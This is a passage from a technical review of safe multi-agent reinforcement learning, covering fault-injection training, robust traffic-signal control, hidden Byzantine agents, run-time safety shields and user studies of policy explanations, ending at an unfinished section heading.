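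In the voltage tasks, each agent is an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. It can supply or absorb reactive power to raise or lower the voltage nearby. Each inverter observes only its own zone, although the voltage at any point depends on power flows everywhere, and some points have no inverter. Agents in different places need different responses, and sharing was less effective. Agents also performed better on the voltage tasks with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95 than with the default 0.99, while higher values worked better in the much longer traffic runs. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of an immediate one, compared with 61% at 0.99. Copying settings from a successful traffic project to a power grid could therefore make the agents perform worse.

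### Training a team to expect faults

If teams fail because they never trained with a faulty member, an obvious remedy is to include faults in training. Letting an adversary disturb the team at every step is simple, but it tends to make the agents excessively cautious. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method called MARTA, which adds two learning programs used only during training. The Switcher determines when a fault occurs and which agent it affects, and the Adversary controls what the faulty agent does.

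One step of training works as follows:

1. Every agent proposes an action according to its own policy.
2. The Adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent.
3. The Switcher chooses 0 for no fault, or the number of one agent.
4. If it chooses agent i, the faulty action replaces that agent's action, and the others act as they intended. In one version, the fault may then persist for several steps.
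5. The team receives its reward r. The Adversary's reward is −r, and so is the Switcher's, except that the Switcher pays an extra cost c for each step with a fault.
6. All of them update their policies. The team learns to work around the faults, and the other two learn to find more harmful ones.

The penalty c keeps the Switcher from causing faults everywhere. Suppose two robots have an expected future reward of 10 if nothing fails, and c is 0.2. On the open floor, the worst fault would lower the expected reward to 9.9. That reduction is smaller than c, so the Switcher does nothing. At the mouth of the narrow aisle, a fault would lower the expected reward to 8, which is a reduction larger than c, so the Switcher causes one. In a simulated road junction, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at entry and exit points. As c approaches zero, training returns to the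 version with constant faults. For engineers who find c hard to choose, Mguni and colleagues offer a variant with a fixed budget of faults.

The paper proves that this contest has a single value in every state s:

v*(s) = min over g of max over π of v(s | π, g) = max over π of min over g of v(s | π, g)

Here g is the Switcher's policy, π is the team's joint policy, and v is the team's expected reward when the Adversary responds as harmfully as it can. The equation means that neither side gains from choosing second, because the highest expected reward the team can guarantee against any Switcher policy equals the lowest to which the Switcher can limit the team, whatever joint policy the team uses.

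The proof uses a rule that re-estimates each state's value as the smaller of the value if nothing fails and c plus the value after the most harmful single fault. In the example, these two numbers are 10 and 10.1 on the open floor, and 10 and 8.2 at the aisle. Applying the rule to any two sets of estimates brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating the rule therefore leads to the same set of values from any starting point, and a version of Q-learning converges to those values.

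This guarantee covers learning with tables or linear formulas. Mguni and colleagues say that it does not extend directly to deep networks, which their experiments use. The update rule also uses the full state and the team's joint action, so it does not remove the difficulty of finding good policies for robots that each see only part of the warehouse.

### How much MARTA gained

The experiments added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, a simpler related method that sums the agents' individual value estimates. The table shows average final returns in tests with faults and the spread across three random seeds.

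| Task | Method | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 agents | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | QMIX | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8 agents | VDN | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 | 9.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag, a pursuit game | QMIX | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
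| Traffic Junction | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |

MARTA improved the average score in every case, but the largest percentage gains started from very low scores. The 116.7% gain started from an average of 2.57, and the spread across seeds was larger than that average. If the rewards follow the usual StarCraft scale, with a maximum of about 20, even the improved team did badly. In the foraging game, where agents must combine their strength to collect food, plain VDN reached the same 0.94 as QMIX with MARTA, although the VDN team faced faults twice as often. Switching from QMIX to VDN would have helped as much as adding MARTA in that game.

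Better evidence for the central idea comes from an experiment that replaced the Switcher with a program that triggered faults at random. The team performed clearly worse in SimpleTag, so choosing the right moments for faults helps more than exposure to faults alone. In Traffic Junction, MARTA also reduced the share of runs with a collision. However, MARTA with QMIX learned more slowly there and trailed plain QMIX for much of training before overtaking it. Once deployed, the team needs no additional computation, unlike a system with filters that check actions at run time.

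MARTA's Switcher disables one agent at a time. Some tests allowed several agents to fail together, but the training does not represent common-cause failures, which may be the more serious danger for a fleet whose agents share parameters.

### Training traffic signals on difficult demand

A team can also fail when all its members work properly but conditions differ from those in training. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, using traffic signals at nine simulated intersections with spacing taken from central Athens. They first trained the signals on one traffic pattern, in which 400 vehicles an hour entered from each of 12 roads and split evenly among the other 11.

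The researchers then prepared eight other patterns. One came from drone recordings of Athens, and they designed the rest, including heavy flows towards the centre, away from it and along one axis. For a joint policy with parameters θ, let Jₖ(θ) be the expected reward under pattern k. Ordinary training maximises the average over whatever traffic the designers supply. Distributionally robust training aims to raise

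J_worst(θ) = min over k of Jₖ(θ)

To do this, the researchers trained a second program to cause congestion. Every ten minutes it receives the average speed and traffic density at each intersection and assigns the eight patterns weights that add up to 1. The simulator uses these weights to blend the patterns. If one pattern sends 900 vehicles an hour down a road and another sends 100, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce 660. The program's reward is the total time vehicles spend waiting, so it learns to choose blends the signals handle badly. The researchers then froze this program and trained the signals further on the traffic it generated. They adapted the idea from robust training for parcel sorting.

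Before this extra training, the worst of the eight patterns was the one from real Athens traffic, with an average queue of 105 vehicles. Afterwards, the queue for that pattern was 33, and the worst pattern had a queue of 51. On a ninth pattern, which neither controller had trained on and which came from a standard model of Sioux Falls, the queue fell from 66 to 38. But the original controller was trained on only one traffic pattern and for less time, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from seeking out the worst cases and how much from more varied and longer training.

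A follow-up paper, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), removed part of this problem. In this study, the baseline controllers trained on all 11 patterns in turn, and the congestion program kept learning as the signals improved. The study tested four training methods on a grid of 25 intersections and a model of 30 intersections in Monaco.

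With PPO, the worst average queue in Monaco fell from 215 vehicles to 55, and the average over all patterns fell from 64 to 16. With MA2C, a method in which each signal also receives information about its neighbours' recent choices, the worst queue fell only from about 49 to 47. MA2C's worst queue was therefore shorter before robust training than PPO's was after it. On the grid, the average queue fell from 95 to 17 with PPO, but only from 115 to 109 with a third method, IA2C. Pei and colleagues warn that some of their largest percentage gains in speed arise because traffic had almost stopped under the baseline.

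Extra training may still explain part of the improvement. The baselines trained for a million steps, and robust training added 1,000 episodes of 6,600 seconds each, or 1.32 million further steps if a step is one five-second decision. The paper leaves a comparison with longer baseline training to future work. It also defers tests against the adaptive signal systems that cities already use, so the results don't yet show whether a city should replace its present signals. Accidents and sudden road closures are also still to be tested.

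### Agents that may be secretly compromised

The problem is harder when nobody knows which agent is faulty. A Byzantine agent is a team member that behaves arbitrarily, and possibly harmfully, because it is defective or under an attacker's control. Filtering out suspicious messages, as many defences in distributed computing do, is not enough for robots, because a robot can cause harm by physically blocking an aisle, whatever messages it sends.

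One response is to train agents to allow for teammates that may be faulty. EIR, a method from 2023, assumes probabilities that particular agents are Byzantine and looks for policies that do well under that uncertainty. In tests by Mguni and colleagues, EIR and MARTA performed about equally when the same agent was always faulty, as in training, but MARTA did better when faults moved unpredictably from agent to agent. Li and colleagues report that teams trained with EIR to withstand harmful actions remained vulnerable to false observations.

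In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) study what a team can learn about a hidden attacker from the team's own results. In their model, a central controller plans an action for each agent. A fixed but unknown group of agents sees the plan and may secretly replace the actions assigned to that group. The controller observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or which actions the agents carried out.

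Let W(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the most harmful replacements, and v* the highest W that any policy can achieve. If the controller uses policy πₖ in episode k and its expected reward against the attacker's actual behaviour is mₖ, then

Σ [v* − W(πₖ)] = Σ [v* − mₖ] + Σ [mₖ − W(πₖ)]

The left side is the security regret, which measures how far the policies fall short of the best protection available. The first sum on the right compares that best protection with the results obtained. The second sum is the response gap, which measures how much worse the attacker could have made those results.

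Suppose a controller chooses robot A or B each day to carry an urgent order, and one of the two is compromised but has so far always followed the plan. Every order arrives, so the records are the same whichever robot is compromised. If the controller picks each robot half the time over 1,000 days, it receives the full reward of 1,000, and the first sum is 0. But an attacker could have stopped the delivery on about 500 of those days, and always choosing the sound robot would have prevented that, so the security regret is about 500. Sun and Wang prove more generally that no learning method can certify security from such records alone unless the attacker's behavior is restricted.

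A long history of good results therefore does not prove that every member of the team is sound. Recording each robot's physical actions would reveal a harmful replacement once it happened and might help investigators find the failed agent, but it would not expose a compromised robot that is still behaving normally.

Defence is possible without detection. Sun and Wang give a learning method that never identifies the compromised agents and never estimates their hidden actions. It looks for policies that do well under the range of outcomes that the attacker appears able to cause. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected security regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

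H² S √(AK) + the expected response gap

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Since the first term grows with the square root of K, four times as many episodes halve its average per episode. If the attacker always does its worst, the response gap is zero and the controller learns to protect itself. An attacker that waits leaves a gap that the controller cannot measure.

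The bound is far from applicable to a practical warehouse system. It assumes central planning and a manageable list of states. Ten robots with four actions each also have about a million joint actions, which would multiply the first term by about 1,000.

The best defence also depends on what the attacker knows. If compromised agents must commit to a strategy before they learn the controller's plan, the controller may benefit from choosing at random, for example between two aisles, so that they cannot predict where to cause trouble. If they see the plan first, randomising has no advantage, and a fixed action for each state and time step can be optimal.

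### The price of robustness

A policy that keeps robots well apart in case one fails may deliver fewer shelves when none do. Suppose an ordinary policy receives a reward of 10 without faults and 2 during a fault, while a robust policy receives 9 and 7. If faults are present a fraction f of the time, the average rewards are 10 − 8f and 9 − 2f. The robust policy has the higher average only if f is more than one sixth.

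In the main MARTA experiments, the probability of a fault at each step was between 10% and 60%. Real robots that failed this often would be unusable. Frequent faults make differences between methods easier to measure, but they also favour robust training, and the main results do not show how much performance a team loses when there are no faults. Where faults are rare, an operator may have to accept lower average performance to improve the worst case. To judge whether this is worthwhile, the operator needs to know how much performance is lost in normal operation, how often faults occur and how much harm they cause.

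The traffic experiments showed no such trade-off, since average queues fell along with the worst ones. Training on difficult traffic may teach skills that are useful in all traffic, or the baselines may not have finished learning. A fair test would give both controllers the same amount of training and compare them on ordinary days as well as bad ones.

The choice of faults also limits these experiments. Researchers decide which disturbances to include, and the adversary in training can only combine what the simulator offers. For example, the congestion program of Pei and colleagues can blend 11 traffic patterns, but it cannot close a road. Li and colleagues found that robustness carries over poorly from one type of disturbance to another, so success on a list of faults is weak evidence that a system will handle faults outside it. Incident reports and maintenance records could make the lists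 more realistic.

Both traffic studies also ran each controller only ten times on each pattern, which is few by the standards of safety engineering. Even if none of the ten runs ended in gridlock, the true rate of gridlock could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Simulators can easily run far more tests, but additional runs only reduce the uncertainty about the simulated city. If the simulated drivers never brake late or block a junction, more runs will not show how the signals perform when real drivers do.

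## Run-time safety guards and what their proofs assume

Robust training makes failures rarer, but it does not rule out any particular accident. Engineers can instead prove properties of a safety guard, a fixed program that checks each action the learned policy proposes before the robots carry it out. The guard is easier to verify because its rule can be as short as "keep enough distance to stop", while the policy may have hundreds of thousands of parameters. If the guard blocks every action that could lead to a collision, the robots cannot collide, whatever the policy proposes. The proof also remains valid after retraining because it does not depend on the policy. The rule that limits how much the speed limit can change between neighbouring signs on Interstate 24 is a simple guard of this type.

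### Shields computed in advance

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute a guard, or shield, from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the world. For two robots approaching a point where two aisles cross, the procedure would be:

1. Engineers write the rule in a formal logic, for instance that A and B are never in the crossing at the same time.
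2. They build a model that contains only what matters for safety, such as positions and speeds, and leave out the open orders.
3. A program marks every state that breaks the rule.
4. It works backwards and also marks any state from which, whatever the robots do, outside events could force them into a marked state. It repeats this until it finds no more.
5. In use, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

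For example, step 4 marks the states in which both robots are too close to the crossing to stop. Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, so robots that start in an unmarked state never enter a marked one if the model is correct. The shield can either restrict the policy to permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it.

A shield that guards against every possible event may block nearly every action, so Könighofer and colleagues also describe a probabilistic shield. It permits an action if the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. This limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. In one of their examples, a risky action breaks the rule 10% of the time, ε is 10%, and h is four. The shield permits the risky action every time because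 the agent could always behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row breaks the rule with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

The best current methods handle models with billions of states. If one robot has 4,000 combinations of position and direction, three robots together have 64 billion.

### Checking that the team can still stop

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, avoid this computation by checking only the state that the robots are about to enter. Their method, multi-agent model predictive shielding, relies on a backup policy, which in their tests makes a robot brake as hard as possible. A state is recoverable if the backup would bring every robot to a safe stop from there. At each step, the guard does the following:

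1. It simulates one step in which all the robots follow their learned policies.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup for up to three seconds.
3. If every robot stops safely, the learned actions go ahead.
4. Otherwise, it switches the robots that would not stop safely to the backup and checks again, since a braking robot may now be in another robot's path.
5. If this process gets stuck without finding a safe combination, all the robots brake.

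Suppose robots A and B approach the crossing at their top speed of 2 metres per second (m/s), and full braking slows a robot by 1 m/s every second. The braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so each robot needs 2 m to stop. A robot has cleared the crossing once it has driven 3 m past the near edge. The guard checks every half second, and each robot covers 1 m in that time at top speed. At the start, A is 3.5 m from the crossing and B is 2.8 m.

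| Time | Proposed actions | Half a second later | Where the robots would stop if both then braked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both keep their speed | A 2.5 m away, B 1.8 m away | A 0.5 m before the crossing, B 0.2 m inside it | Allow |
| 0.5 s | Both keep their speed | A 1.5 m away, B 0.8 m away | A 0.5 m inside, B 1.2 m inside | Block |
| 0.5 s | A brakes, B keeps its speed | A 1.6 m away and slower, B 0.8 m away | A 0.5 m before the crossing, B 1.2 m inside it | Allow |

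The guard can allow the learned actions at the start because A could still stop in time afterwards, even though B could not. Half a second later, one of the robots has to brake. If A brakes, B clears the crossing 2.4 seconds later, and A can then drive on.

MAMPS would brake both robots at 0.5 seconds, because it brakes every robot involved in the simulated collision. Trying all combinations would show that braking A is enough, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional robot. The guard can also block safe actions because braking is its only way to avoid a collision. For instance, it does not check whether a robot too close to stop might clear the crossing before the other arrives.

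In the proof, if the current state is recoverable and every robot brakes fully, the next state is also recoverable, so the guard always has at least one safe option. Robots that start from a safe standstill therefore never collide.

In simulations with three or four robots and three or four obstacles, the MAMPS guard prevented every collision. Without it, robots in the hardest setting stayed safe for a whole run less than half the time, even though training had penalised collisions. The guarded team reached its goals nearly as often as the unguarded one with three robots, but much less often with four, probably because the robots had to brake for one another more often. With a simpler guard that braked the whole team whenever one robot was at risk, the team often reached a tenth as many goals as with MAMPS.

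### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) measures the safety margin that remains in state x. The state is safe as long as h(x) is not negative. The guard permits an action only if

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ) h(xₜ), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −κh, with κ > 0. In discrete time, each step may use up at most a fraction κ of the remaining margin h. After t steps, at least (1 − κ)ᵗ of the original margin is left, so the margin never becomes negative. The guard usually selects the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy proposed.

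Suppose B has the right of way at the crossing. A's margin is then its distance to the crossing minus its braking distance:

h = d − v²/2b

At the start this is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 m. With κ at 0.5, at least 0.75 m has to remain half a second later. If A kept its speed, only 0.5 m would remain, so the guard makes A brake gently, at about 0.23 m/s². The model predictive guard would have let A drive at full speed for another half second and then braked hard.

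The proof also requires that a permitted action always exists within the limits of the motors and brakes. This is true for A in the example, because full braking leaves the margin unchanged. But if A must also keep above a minimum speed because another robot is close behind, there may be no action that satisfies both conditions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses barrier functions that are "recursively feasible", meaning that if a permitted action exists now, one will also exist at every later step.

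### A safety layer for a power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a guard on simulated transmission grids. The system has one controller rather than a team. A high-level policy proposes to disconnect a line or do nothing, and a fixed safety layer simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed its permitted load. The main text sets the limit at 1.0 times a line's capacity and replaces a blocked action with the most similar safe one, but the appendix sets it at 0.98 and replaces the action with doing nothing.

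Malik trained the policies on a small grid. Under normal conditions, adding the layer to a simple, single-level policy increased the average time before a breakdown from 164 to 188 steps, out of a maximum of 200. Malik then tested the controllers with a forced line outage and on a larger grid without retraining.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load | Blocked actions per run |
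|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage | Single-level policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Single-level policy with layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical policy with layer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single-level policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Safety layer only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy with layer | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

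The layer helped the single-level policy survive the outage about three times as long, but it did not keep the lines within their limits. Peak line loading still averaged 1.14, although Malik says the layer enforces safety regardless of the policy. This is probably because blocking harmful actions does not fix an overload that the outage itself causes. The layer also checks only one step ahead, so it can miss overloads that develop later.

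In the outage test, the hierarchical controller stayed within the limits with almost no blocked actions, so little of its success can be due to the layer. Malik did not report an outage test of the hierarchical policy without the layer, which would have shown how much the layer contributed. On the large grid, the layer lowered the hierarchical policy's peak load from 0.98 to 0.87, but the single-level policy had a peak of 0.88 without the layer. These results support adding a layer to a weak policy, but they do not show that it makes any policy safe. Malik leaves control by several agents to future work.

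### When an assumption fails

Each guard's proof depends on conditions that engineers have to check separately. The table shows how four of these conditions could fail at the crossing just after the guard has commanded A to brake, 2.5 m from the edge, and let B continue.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The floor is wet and A brakes at 0.75 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | A needs 2.67 m and stops 0.17 m inside the crossing |
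| Data arrive in time | The guard's position for A is 0.3 seconds old | A is really 1.9 m away and stops 0.1 m inside |
| The backup works | A's brakes fail | A enters at full speed, 0.35 seconds after B |
| Every robot follows the guard | A runs old software without the guard | A enters at full speed, although its brakes work |

In all four cases, B is still in the crossing when A enters. The planned gap of half a metre would have covered a delay of up to 0.25 seconds. Engineers can plan for larger gaps, but the robots then brake earlier and deliver less.

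Some designs are more vulnerable to these failures than others. A shield computed in advance can treat an unguarded robot as part of the environment and prepare for anything it might do, but it then has to forbid more actions. MAMPS assumes that the robots' movements are fully predictable and that one computer knows the state of every robot, so the robots lose some of the independence that makes separate policies attractive. None of the designs corrects a camera that fails to detect a robot, and an attacker who controls a robot could also switch off its guard.

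A working backup is easier to find in some systems than in others. A warehouse robot that has stopped in a clear aisle is safe, but a drone cannot stop its motors in the air, and a power grid can remain overloaded while its controller does nothing. Engineers also need a plan for when the team is already in a state the shield should have prevented, because the proof no longer applies there. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either using a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action.

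### Guards that block each other

A guard for the whole team needs information about every robot. Engineers can instead give each robot its own guard so that the robots can act independently, but separate guards can block each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe.

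At the crossing, 1 could mean driving in and 0 waiting. A guard for the whole team can block only (1, 1), where both robots drive in, and permit the other three pairs. But A's own guard has no information about B's choice, so it can permit driving in only if that is safe whatever B does. Because B might also drive in, A always has to wait. B has to wait for the same reason, so the robots never collide but also never cross.

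Sometimes a separate guard cannot permit any action. In a simulated warehouse, Adalat and colleagues required empty robots not to stay in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether an empty robot gets out of the way depends on how both robots move in the same step, so in some states none of its actions is certain to satisfy the rule, and its guard has nothing to permit. In three of the six test environments, ordinary separate guards could not enforce the chosen safety rule.

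One solution is to let the guards rely on each other. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) presents a method that computes a shield for each agent based on guarantees about the others, and the agents do not need to communicate during operation. According to Adalat and colleagues, the method needs a fixed order in which each agent relies only on guarantees from agents before it. That could work for a line of vehicles in which each relies on the one ahead, but not for robots that depend on each other.

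Adalat and colleagues removed the need for an order by checking all the obligations together. In one test, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third passes through, and the third must always have a way back. An ordinary guard keeps the third robot away from the doors because another robot might step off its plate. The new guards oblige the other two to stay on their plates until the third reaches its goal, so the third can pass safely.

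Before training, a program checks whether a set of obligations implies the team's safety rule and whether every robot will always have an action that respects the obligations. In the largest tests, it examined up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390. Another program then tried certified sets during training and favoured those that earned the team more reward. Where ordinary separate guards were possible, the new ones earned more reward and approached the results of a centrally controlled team. The robots can coordinate without communicating, but each must be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds guards for agents with partial views, and agents using its best combinations of guard and policy often reached their targets without collisions.

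However, robots that rely on each other are more vulnerable when one of them fails. If a technician removes a robot from its plate, the door closes and traps the third robot. The ordinary guard would have prevented this by never letting the third robot through the door.

Engineers can also add a maximum wait to the safety rule, such as "no robot waits longer than 60 seconds." A shield can treat this limit in the same way as a collision, because it is violated at a definite moment. "Every robot eventually crosses" is hard to enforce, because no finite wait proves that a robot will never cross. If no shield can both prevent collisions and keep waits under the limit, engineers find this out when they compute the shield, before the robots are in use.

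### Verifying the trained policy

Even a perfect guard does not show how the policy behaves within the permitted actions, such as how often the robots delay each other. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents a method for checking the policy itself. The method combines a trained policy with a probabilistic model of its environment. Because the policy determines how likely each action is in each state, the model checker Storm can calculate the probability of an event such as a collision within 100 steps. The calculation includes rare events that a simulation might miss, as long as the model contains them.

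The method requires the next state to depend only on the present state and action, so it does not directly suit policies with memory, which robots with partial views often need. Engineers also have to repeat the calculation whenever they retrain the policy. For teams, *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021) checks learned behaviour on a simplified model. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) reviews methods for agents that cooperate or compete.

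Calculating such probabilities from a formal model is called quantitative verification. Riley's doctoral thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), uses it before training. In one case study, two simulated robots patrolling part of a nuclear plant must visit eight points three times each while keeping the probability of radiation damage below 10%. Riley's abstract model includes only the robots' locations, the number of visits to each point, and the battery use and risk of each trip. It leaves out how the robots drive. The program PRISM calculates plans that balance battery use against risk, and an engineer chooses one. The robots then learn using only actions that fit the plan.

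The calculated risk stayed at about 7% throughout five training runs. Robots that trained without a plan repeatedly exceeded the 10% limit, even late in training and with a penalty for damage. The guarantee applies to the plan and the abstract model, so it depends on correct estimates of the risk of each trip. Riley did not verify the trained policies.

The abstract model in this case study has up to 4⁸ × 8² states, or about four million, because each of the eight points has four possible visit counts and each of the two robots can be at any point. With ten robots, it would have about 70 trillion. Riley's largest team had three robots. The thesis does not establish an upper limit, but it describes verification with more than three robots as demanding, and the available tools also had difficulty with more than two objectives at once. Larger teams need rules that engineers can check locally,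 such as the one for neighbouring signs on Interstate 24.

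## Studies of whether people understand explanations of joint policies

If two robots are stuck at opposite ends of an aisle, the technician who has to free them needs to know which robot normally goes first, what each is waiting for, and which other robots depend on them. An explanation of a team's behavior therefore has to cover what each robot does, in what order, and which robots depend on each other.

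Explaining each robot separately can give a false picture of the team. Suppose A and B often meet at the narrow aisle. In 40% of these meetings, A drives in and B either waits or takes a detour, equally often. In another 40%, the roles are reversed. In the remaining 20%, one robot waits and the other takes a detour, and each is equally likely to be the one that waits. Overall, each robot drives in 40% of the time, waits 30% and takes a detour 30%. Each robot's most likely action is to drive in, so summarising their most likely actions separately would wrongly suggest that they both drive in and collide.

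### Explaining a centrally controlled team

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents explanations for teams that follow one central policy that has access to every agent's state. In its main example, a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one vehicle, and removing the obstacle requires both vehicles.

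Their program runs the trained team many times and records only certain yes-or-no facts, such as whether the drone has detected the victim. From these records it builds a simplified model with 63 states and 577 transitions, and estimates each transition's probability from how often it occurred. The program then finds the most probable path from start to finish by assigning each transition of probability p a length of −log p and searching for the shortest path. A chart shows this path with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In the example, the drone and one vehicle rescue the victim, both vehicles remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

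Even the most probable path may be uncommon. The example path has seven transitions, and if each had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path in 21% of runs.

Users can also ask when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under certain conditions. To answer a "when" question, the program finds the shortest logical rule that separates the states in which the action occurs from the others. A method designed for single agents produced an answer about the drone's rescue that included irrelevant facts about the fire and the obstacle and omitted the need for a ground vehicle. Boggess and colleagues fixed this by specifying which robots and facts matter for each task. Part of the explanation therefore comes from the engineers' knowledge of the task rather than the trained policy.

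The explanations were tested on 116 people. On average, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart, compared with 0.9 with an animation of the same events. They answered 5.2 of 6 correctly with the improved answers to queries, compared with 2.3 with the single-agent method. The statistical tests appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several, which would overstate the certainty of the results. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

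### Questions about the order of tasks

A user may also have a different plan in mind and want to know why the robots don't follow it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, give the example of a user who asks why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first, leaving robot II to put out the fire by itself afterwards. Their program turns the plan into a formula:

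P > 0 [ ◊ (τ₁ ∧ ◊ τ₂) ]

Here τ₁ stands for robots I and II removing the obstacle, τ₂ for robot II putting out the fire alone, and ◊ for "eventually". The formula is true if there is any chance that τ₁ happens and then τ₂. The model checker PRISM, which Riley used for the patrol robots, searches the simplified model for a path where this happens. If there is none, the program runs the team again from the situations that come closest to the user's plan and adds what it observes to the model. If the plan still fails, the program gives a reason for the first failure, such as that the fire has to be put out before the obstacle is removed. It then corrects that part of the plan and continues until it has explained every failure.

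The program bases a negative answer on the sampled runs, so it could miss an order that the robots rarely follow. In the experiments, it added ten runs of up to 50 steps. The slowest query, for a team of nine, took 127 seconds, which may be too long for an operator dealing with a fault.

In a test with 88 people, participants answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would have given 1.3, so people did worse with the single-agent explanations than they would have by guessing. Those explanations covered only the first failure in a plan, and half the plans had several. The study therefore shows that incomplete explanations can mislead people, but it doesn't show how much the new ones help, because it had no group without explanations.

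### Teams without a shared clock

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended this work to teams whose members act on their own observations. Each robot records only its own tasks, and without a shared clock the records may not show whether A finished a task before C did. The researchers therefore summarise a run as a Hasse diagram, in which arrows connect only tasks whose order is known. Suppose three warehouse robots have these records:

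| Robot | Tasks in the order completed |
|---|---|
| A | Move a pallet with B, deliver shelf 1, carry a heavy shelf with B |
| B | Move the pallet with A, carry the heavy shelf with A |
| C | Deliver shelf 2 |

The program builds the diagram as follows:

1. It creates a starting point and adds A's three tasks, with an arrow from each to the next.
2. B's two tasks are already there, so it adds B's name to them and draws an arrow from the pallet to the heavy shelf.
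3. It adds C's delivery with an arrow from the starting point.
4. It removes the arrow from the pallet to the heavy shelf, because the route through shelf 1 already gives that order.

The finished diagram has two branches:

- start → pallet (A, B) → shelf 1 (A) → heavy shelf (A, B)
- start → shelf 2 (C)

C may have made its delivery at any point during the run. The diagram also shows that B was idle between its two tasks because A was still delivering shelf 1 and B could not carry the heavy shelf alone. B's own record does not include this reason.

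Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is a correct and complete summary of one episode. "Correct" means that on any path, each robot's tasks appear in the order it completed them. "Complete" means that each robot's whole sequence of tasks appears on at least one path. In the example, the upper branch contains the full sequences of A and B, and the lower branch contains C's.

The theorem does not cover causes or future runs. It may be chance that A delivered shelf 1 before carrying the heavy shelf. To describe likely future behaviour, the researchers suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But in a rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so there was no most frequent one. The diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same count can describe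 different plans.

In the largest tests, the diagrams had 7 to 20 nodes, while a set of separate graphs, one per agent, had 265 to 1,274. This comparison favors the diagrams because each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover 100 episodes.

To answer questions, the program combines diagrams from many episodes. It uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. If someone asked when A and B carry the heavy shelf, the answer could include that C "may" have to deliver shelf 2 first, although that delivery is unrelated. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answer were uncertain. An operator could do little with such a list. The single-agent method gave 267 conditions for the same case and presented all of them as certain.

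### What the participants in these studies did

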